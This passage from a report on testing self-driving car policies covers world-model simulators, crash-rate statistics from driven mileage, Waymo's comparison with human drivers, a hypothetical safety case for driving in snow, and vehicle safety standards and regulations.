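The new model's three errors were all in the last frame before the dummy moved, where braking early did little harm. The model was not trained on footage from this van, so the result is more independent than the 86% figure. However, the 60 moments come from only six short drives, the van was moving at about 2 to 4 metres per second in the frames before the crossing, and neither model controlled it.

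The new world model is too slow to use while a car is driving. It takes 23 seconds to generate one video, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 300 metres. This delay matters less for tests that a developer runs overnight. The model also uses a single front camera, so it can't anticipate a vehicle approaching from outside that view.

### Actions outside the log

A world model, like off-policy evaluation, is reliable only for actions that recorded drivers took, but a policy under test will choose some actions that are rare or absent in the log. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

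In a closed-loop test, a single action outside what the log covers can affect everything after it. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and one in 100 is outside the log's coverage. Over ten seconds, the chance of at least one such decision is 63%, and the rest of the video then depends on a guess about its result. At one in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. The test is therefore least reliable for the policies that drive least like the recorded drivers, including the most dangerous ones. If the guesses also tend towards safe outcomes, as Vista's did, the test overrates dangerous policies the most.

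A convincing video of an unusual manoeuvre shows that a world model can depict the event, but not that the car or the other drivers would have behaved that way. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that the developers of Vista and another model, Drive-WM, present such videos as evidence that their models can answer what-if questions.

### How hard simulated drivers brake

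The traffic around the tested car may move incorrectly even when the car itself moves correctly. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated traffic with recorded traffic in 288 difficult six-second scenes, with Alpamayo 1.5 driving the tested car. Whenever another vehicle sped up or slowed down in response to the traffic, the study measured how close that vehicle was to a collision when it started to react and how hard it accelerated or braked. The overlap between the simulated and recorded values ranges from 0, when they have no values in common, to 1, when they have the same distribution.

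| Traffic | Overlap, time to collision at start of reaction | Overlap, peak acceleration | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | | | 3.5% |
| RealEngine | 0.86 | 0.43 | 12.7% |
| OmniNWM | 0.75 | 0.15 | 23.1% |
| World Engine | 0.95 | 0.58 | 10.4% |
| Hu and colleagues' system | 0.98 | 0.87 | 9.7% |

(The 3.5% for recorded traffic comes from overlaps between labelled boxes, which need not be real crashes. The OmniNWM figures are less certain because the researchers had to estimate the vehicles' movements from generated video.)

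World Engine's vehicles started to react at about the right moment but reacted about twice as hard as recorded vehicles, with a median peak acceleration or braking of 4.7 metres per second squared instead of 2.3. RealEngine's vehicles slowed down in 73% of their reactions, compared with 46% in the logs, and covered 27% less distance.

Differences of this size can change a test result. Suppose a car pulls out in front of another that is closing on it at 10 metres per second. If the driver behind brakes at 4.7 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 10.6 metres before the cars match speed. At 2.3 metres per second squared, it shrinks by 21.7 metres. A policy that pulls into a 15-metre gap would pass a test with the harder braking and cause a crash with the gentler braking. A real driver might brake harder in an emergency, but the tester would need data on such emergencies to know.

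The researchers' own system looks best, partly because they trained its drivers with a reward for matching the same measurements used to judge it, though on different logs. Its vehicles still collided almost three times as often as the bounding boxes in the recorded traffic overlapped.

A simulator that shows the wrong brake lights or indicators can also make a policy drive differently, even if every vehicle is in the right place. In many reconstructed scenes, a vehicle's lights stay as they were in the recording even if the simulated vehicle brakes or changes lanes. When Hu and colleagues made the lights match the vehicles' actions, Alpamayo 1.5's path changed by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of the scenes, and openpilot's in 22%.

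### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels for judging how far a test in a world model can be trusted. A model has to meet the requirements of each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What the developer must show | What a test result then means |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing about the policy |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | The simulator responds to the policy, but perhaps wrongly |
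| L2 | Reactions match real behaviour within declared conditions and for a declared time, and the simulator refuses other inputs | The result is valid within those limits |
| L3 | The developer can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Failures outside the limits are visible but still don't count as evidence |
| L4 | Results within the limits correlate with results in the real world | The result counts as evidence of safety |

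The limits at L2 resemble an operational design domain, except that they depend on the model's training data. Declaring that a simulator covers snow doesn't make its snow accurate. Refusing unsuitable inputs also requires a way to detect unfamiliar conditions, which is subject to the same false alarms and misses as in a car.

The paper that proposes the ladder does not test whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order, and it applies only the lowest ones to real models.

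### The better-looking model followed actions less well

One study compared two world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each generated 400 videos in response to commands such as turning, speeding up or stopping. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from each video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| The same, with more weight on motion faults | 52 | 86 |
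| Correct manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| Longest period with an average error under 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked more like real ones, but Epona's followed the commands better. This is possible because the first two measures compare the whole collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones, without checking which command produced which video. In symbols, they look at

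$$p(o')=\sum_a p(a)\,p(o'\mid a)$$

where $p(a)$ is how often each action $a$ occurs and $o'$ is the resulting video. A closed-loop test depends on $p(o'\mid a)$ for each action separately. Suppose half the commands are left turns and half are right turns, and a model makes every turn perfectly but in the wrong direction. The collection as a whole would look exactly right, so the model would get a perfect visual score.

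The Wisconsin study found a similar gap. Its model was comparable to or better than Vista and GEM on standard measures of video quality, but those measures did not reflect the difference in how many of the crashes each model generated. The Wisconsin model generated about seven times as many as GEM and almost ten times as many as Vista.

Epona did better than Vista but is still a poor basis for judging a policy. In 72% of Epona's videos, the car ended more than three metres from where it should have been, and half a lane is only 1.8 metres wide. Both models were also poor at following commands to start and stop, and many safety tests are about stopping.

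The comparison has some weaknesses. The network that estimated the paths was off by 0.77 metres on average even on real video. Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers generated Epona's through software that translated the commands. They also didn't compare either model's behaviour with measured vehicle motion, so the results put both models at L1, with only a partial measurement towards L2. One pair of models is enough to show that better-looking videos don't always follow commands more accurately, but not to show how often they fail to.

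### Xiaomi's six policy versions

The best evidence for world-model tests comes from the car maker Xiaomi. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of the company's driving policy ranked in the same order in its world model as in tests with real vehicles. As examples, it gives correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late deceleration.

The correlations are negative, meaning that one number tends to fall as the other rises, probably because one counts failures and the other is a score for which higher is better, such as the distance between failures. If both counted hazardous lane changes, the versions that did worst in simulation would have done best on the road, which contradicts the matching order of the versions in simulation and on the road. Xiaomi's account doesn't define either number, so readers can't confirm this explanation.

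A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of putting all six policies in the right order. But successive versions of a policy usually get better. If these did, sorting them by release date would have given much the same order without any simulation. The correlations are also uncertain with so few points. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.24 to 0.99 for the strength of the first and about 0.09 to 0.98 for the second. The account doesn't give the distance driven, the number of events or the results for any other measure.

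Survivorship bias is another concern. Xiaomi included about 78,000 clips of crashes and other rare events in the earlier stages of training, some of them from game engines and video generators. But the final stage used only driving and robot recordings, and Xiaomi used the resulting model for the comparison. Xiaomi does not report how often that model generates a crash when one should occur.

### Why the right order does not give a crash rate

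A simulator can rank policies correctly while being badly wrong about how often they crash. Let $p$ be the share of scenes in which a policy would really crash, $s$ the share of those crashes that the simulator reproduces, and $f$ the share of safe scenes in which it generates a false crash. The crash rate in simulation is then

$$\hat p = sp+f(1-p)$$

Given enough scenes, the more dangerous policy gets the higher rate if $s$ and $f$ are the same for every policy and $s$ is larger than $f$. Even Vista's 9% and 2% would satisfy the second condition.

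Simulated crash rates can be almost meaningless when real crashes are rare. Suppose a simulator reproduces 86% of crashes and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one policy crashes in one scene out of 10,000 and another crashes in two, their simulated crash rates are 1.009% and 1.017%. Both rates are far too high, and the policy that is twice as dangerous looks less than 1% worse. Telling the two apart would take about ten million independent scenes for each policy.

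The order can also be wrong if $s$ differs between policies. Suppose policy A crashes in 2% of scenes and the simulator reproduces 80% of those crashes. Policy B crashes in 4%, but its crashes come from unusual manoeuvres that the log doesn't cover, so the simulator reproduces only 30% of them. With no false alarms, A's simulated crash rate is 1.6% and B's is 1.2%, so the more dangerous policy looks safer. Six versions of one policy probably make similar manoeuvres, so they are less likely to expose this problem than policies with different designs.

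Xiaomi's two measures also do not measure crashes. A new version may brake earlier in everyday traffic and still fail to detect an overturned lorry.

### A test that could establish rates

A stronger test would compare the number of events the simulator predicts with the number that occur on the road. The developer would choose the routes and conditions and publish the simulator's predictions before driving the same policies on real roads with safety drivers. Suppose the simulator predicts 10, 20 and 30 late decelerations for three policies, and the safety drivers count 31, 58 and 92. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and its predictions correlate almost perfectly with the counts, but it predicts only about a third of the events.

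The policies should differ in design. At least one should be known to drive badly, and another should have been trained inside the simulator, because such a policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's faults.

Crashes are too rare and too dangerous to count this way, so the developer would need to stage them on a closed track with soft dummy cars and pedestrians. The developer could then run each scene on the track and in the simulator, and estimate $s$ from the impacts and $f$ from the near misses. The Fitchburg recordings are a small step toward this, but the tested policy would have to do the driving.

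Past failures on the road can also help. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes starting a world model from a recording made shortly before a policy failed, then letting the policy drive to see whether it fails again. This could give an estimate of $s$ for known failures. Estimating $f$ would require similar events that the policy handled safely. So far, the developers have published no figures from the road and have reported only that road testers noticed improvements in a policy trained with the model.

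A developer could test a simulator with as few as 59 staged impacts. If the simulator reproduced all of them, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it reproduces at least 95% of impacts of that kind. Snow, darkness and unfamiliar junctions would each need their own set of impacts. To turn the results into crashes per mile, the developer would also need to know how often a car encounters each kind of scene, which only driving on real roads can show.

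## Mileage evidence, safety cases and regulation

Driving on real roads gives the most direct evidence of how often a policy crashes, but serious crashes are so rare that a developer needs an enormous number of miles to estimate their rate. Miles driven in dry weather are also little help in judging how a policy drives on snow. A developer who wants to deploy a policy in new conditions therefore has to combine mileage with other evidence. A safety case presents the combined evidence as a structured argument that the policy is safe enough to use in those conditions.

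### What a crash-free record shows

Suppose crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of having none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

A company whose cars drive a million miles without a crash can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3 per million miles.

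In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If $R$ is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the number of death-free miles that gives confidence $C$ is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during those miles, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate this low to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

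Accepting less confidence shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the test to 64 million miles. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

### The same record, split by weather

Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles, 0.5% of them in snow. Even if it had no crashes in those one million snowy miles, its crash rate in snow could still be as high as 3 per million miles, which is about 275 times the death rate for human driving.

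The next table lists how many crash-free miles a company would need to show that its policy is no worse than human drivers. The first two human rates come from Waymo's benchmark for cities with hardly any snow, so they are only a rough guide to how people drive in snow.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Total driving, if 0.5% is in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 160 million |
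| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 2.9 billion |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 55 billion |

A serious problem in snow can also go unnoticed in an overall crash rate. If the policy crashed 20 times as often in snow as elsewhere, its overall rate would be only about 10% higher than if snow made no difference. For a fleet that would otherwise have 134 injury crashes in 200 million miles, that means about 13 more, a difference that chance alone often causes.

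### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in four steps:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, whoever was at fault.
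2. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in the centre of a city and twice in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, their average is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 4.8.

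The counts in this table follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. There were three serious crashes against an expected 58, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

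The largest share of the improvement, about 46%, comes from junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The comparison excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed. It also excludes the incidents behind the flood and construction-zone recalls. The flooding was in San Antonio, which isn't among the five areas Waymo covers, and the construction zones were on freeways.

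Waymo breaks its results down by city but not by weather. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, with Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta in between. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) listed weather and hours of operation among the factors that a meaningful comparison should account for. The current comparison adjusts for neither, because public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Waymo could presumably publish crash rates for its own cars in rain and in dry weather, but it couldn't do so for snow because none of these cities gets much.

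### What independent researchers found

The method has passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. The more useful check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the narrative reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

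Results for individual cities were less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there was little data. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%. The two studies count different crashes over different years, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its own cars use.

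Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Without the mileage driven in wet weather, nobody can calculate a crash rate from that count. Even with it, the rate would be imprecise, because two observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 crashes over the same mileage.

Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

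Their more basic objection is that a service isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a policy can beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo agrees that the comparison doesn't settle whether its cars are safe enough, and says it decides this before each release through its safety case.

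### Why old miles lose value

The 3/N rule assumes a constant crash rate, and retraining the policy can change that rate. For example, the recovery training in *LaWanle* made the policy worse at ordinary turns in one simulator.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update introduces a fault that makes serious crashes 50 times as frequent. The expected crash rate is then 49% higher than the old record suggests, and no number of miles with the old version can reduce that figure. If the company drives four million miles a week, two weeks without a serious crash rule out only rates above 0.37 per million miles for the new version, which is almost twice the human benchmark. Waymo pools all its releases to gain statistical power, so its comparison with human drivers describes the service's history better than it describes the software now in its cars.

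Miles driven by an old version are still useful evidence if the developer can show that the new version differs only slightly. If the two versions make nearly the same decisions on millions of recorded moments, their crash rates are probably similar. But this comparison is open-loop, so it can't show how any remaining differences will compound when the new version is driving.

In a new city, the same policy faces different situations. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Moving from Phoenix to Los Angeles changes the streets and the other drivers. In Minneapolis, snow also changes tire grip, sensor data and where people walk.

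### A safety case for snow

A hypothetical company's cars have driven 200 million miles in warm cities, and the company now wants to operate through the winter in a northern one. Its main claim is that the current software poses no unreasonable risk on mapped streets, at up to 30 mph, on packed snow and with at least 100 metres of visibility. Six smaller claims support it. The evidence in this example is invented but realistic in scale.

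| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The training data cover these conditions | 500 hours of local driving in snow, sorted by light, depth and road type | Few cyclists or children |
| 2. The car detects a pedestrian 53 metres away in falling snow | 59 track trials with a dummy, no misses | One kind of snowfall, clean sensors |
| 3. The car can stop within 53 metres | Braking tests on packed snow | Ice under the snow |
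| 4. The simulator predicts how the car behaves in snow | Matching results for the 59 trials | Scenes in which other drivers skid |
| 5. The car recognises worse conditions and stops somewhere safe | Alarm tests during two storms | Snowbanks where it would pull over |
| 6. The crash rate is acceptable | 100,000 miles in snow with safety drivers, no injury crash | Limits the rate only to 30 per million miles |

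A car travelling at 30 mph needs 53 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and the friction coefficient is 0.2. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it would need 98 metres.

The sixth claim has the weakest evidence. Its limit of 30 injury crashes per million miles is eight times Waymo's human benchmark, so the argument has to rest mainly on the first five claims. The second claim is also weaker than it looks, because 59 trials without a miss are compatible with the car missing one pedestrian in 20. Showing that it misses no more than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

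### What the three standards require

Three voluntary standards deal with different parts of this table. None of them sets a crash rate that a car has to achieve.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a lidar works as designed but loses a pedestrian in falling snow. Engineers call protection against these hazards the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from those it finds, and argue that few dangerous conditions remain unknown. The developer also has to set its own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum crash rate, and work out how much testing would support a claim that the system meets it. The 3/N rule is one way to calculate that amount of testing for the sixth claim.

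Developers can estimate how often new kinds of hazard will appear by counting the kinds they have met only once. Suppose 1,000 hours of driving in snow reveal 40 kinds of hazard, 12 of which occurred only once. A statistical rule by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates that new kinds will appear at a rate of about 12 per 1,000 hours, or one every 83 hours. A fleet of 100 cars would meet more than one an hour. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new hazards will be, and it assumes that the coming winter resembles the last one.

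UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case itself. It requires the developer to state claims, connect them to evidence and let an independent assessor examine the argument. It also includes long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider. In the snow example, an assessor might ask whether a snowplough's spray could blind every sensor at once. UL 4600 also requires indicators that show when a claim has stopped being true. For the second claim, the company could record each time a car first detects a pedestrian from less than 53 metres away. If that happens too often, the claim is false and the cars should stop driving in snow, even if nobody has been hurt.

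ISO/PAS 8800 applies to machine learning in road vehicles and has the most detailed requirements for data. The developer must use the safety requirements to decide what the data should contain, check for gaps and wrong labels, keep test data separate from training data, and maintain the collection as conditions change. For the first claim, it is therefore not enough to describe the data as 500 hours. The company would have to show that the hours include people crossing at night in heavy snow, and that the test set doesn't come from the same few storms as the training set. If a world model generated some of the snow, the company would also need evidence that a policy reacts to generated snow as it does to real snow.

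Established practice fits simulation worst. Oefinger and colleagues point out that nobody had adapted the usual methods of accrediting simulators to generative world models, and that the most recent standards document on simulation mentions these models but sets no conditions for accepting their results. The levels they propose are meant to fill this gap. In the snow example, the 59 trials could support using the simulator for pedestrians crossing in front of the car, but not for a lorry sliding through a junction.

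### The UN rules

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects the forum's documents, dates the first, a Global Technical Regulation, to June 24. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan were among those that voted for it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and gives written notice if it concludes that it can't adopt it.

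The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

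Both texts require an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The automated vehicle has to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements than on fixed tests with pass marks. That suits a learned policy, because a developer could train it to pass any fixed set of tests. But Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues that comparing the vehicle with a hypothetical careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria for the comparison.

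Virtual testing counts as evidence if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible. A June amendment requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). In an explanation of the draft, the European Commission wrote that authorities could also run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope of the tools (text on GlobalAutoRegs). Under these rules, a company could submit simulated drives on snow, but they would be weak evidence if the simulator had never been compared with real braking on snow.

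The forum is also discussing whether virtual tests may replace physical ones in its other regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, safety margins and the authorities' qualifications among the unresolved issues.

### US, EU and UK rules

| | Before deployment | Virtual testing | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards | No approval step in which to assess it | Crash reports, investigations, recalls |
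| UN Regulation No. 185, from 2027 if adopted | An authority assesses the safety management and safety case | The maker documents its tools' scope and limits | Monitoring and reporting |
| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type | The authority assesses results from virtual tools | The maker reports data from use |
| United Kingdom, 2024 act | The government authorises the vehicle | Detailed rules still to follow | Continuing duties, investigations, sanctions |

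No federal agency in the United States approves a driving policy before it carries passengers. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA has studied how 81 of them could apply to automated vehicles. The government is looking for rules to remove, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA asked in January which standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. NHTSA has also sought to renew a streamlined version of its crash-reporting requirement for three years. States can also regulate automated vehicles, and California requires permits for testing and for driverless service.

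The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios the system has to handle, and criteria for judging results from virtual tools.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is similar to the UN's. It also makes a named company responsible for how an authorised car drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier pilot services.

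### Approval before deployment, or recall afterwards

The argument for approval is that a recall begins only after the public has faced the risk. In the construction zones, for example, several Waymo cars made the same mistake before the company reacted. Consumer Reports argues that without independent assessment, a safety case may become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. In the snow example, an outside assessor could ask about ice and snowbanks before the first storm, while the company has a commercial reason to judge the gaps in those areas acceptable.

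An authority can't demand proof of a low death rate before approving a driving policy, because nobody can drive enough miles to provide it. A short driving test can show basic driving skills but can't assess safety performance, according to testimony from RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked. The authority also depends on the manufacturer's data and needs staff who understand it. If every retrained policy needs a new approval, known faults may take longer to fix.

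Delaying deployment can also lead to more deaths if the new system is safer than the drivers it replaces. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that cars in widespread use would travel more miles and so improve faster. Suppose a service drives 100 million miles a year and halves the human rate of serious crashes, from 0.21 to 0.105 per million miles. Each year of delay then results in about ten more serious crashes. If the service instead doubles the human rate, each year of operation adds 21. The argument for early deployment therefore depends on how quickly monitoring can show whether the service is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

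In ordinary driving, a regulator can detect a service with twice the human rate of serious crashes fairly quickly. Over 43 million miles, human drivers would have about nine serious crashes and the worse service about 18. A regulator who intervened at 15 crashes would catch such a service 79% of the time and would wrongly stop one that matched human drivers 4% of the time. A service that drives 100 million miles a year would cover this distance in about five months.

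In snow, the same method would take 86 years, because only 0.5% of the miles are driven in snow. By then the company would have replaced the policy many times. A regulator who wants to monitor driving in snow has to rely on more frequent events, such as slides, near misses and late detections of pedestrians, and know the mileage in snow. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory mileage reports by month and location, and Consumer Reports wants companies to state how far the system drove and whether it was outside its operational design domain at the time of a crash. Neither asks for mileage by weather, and a monthly total for a northern city would still mix snowy days with dry ones.
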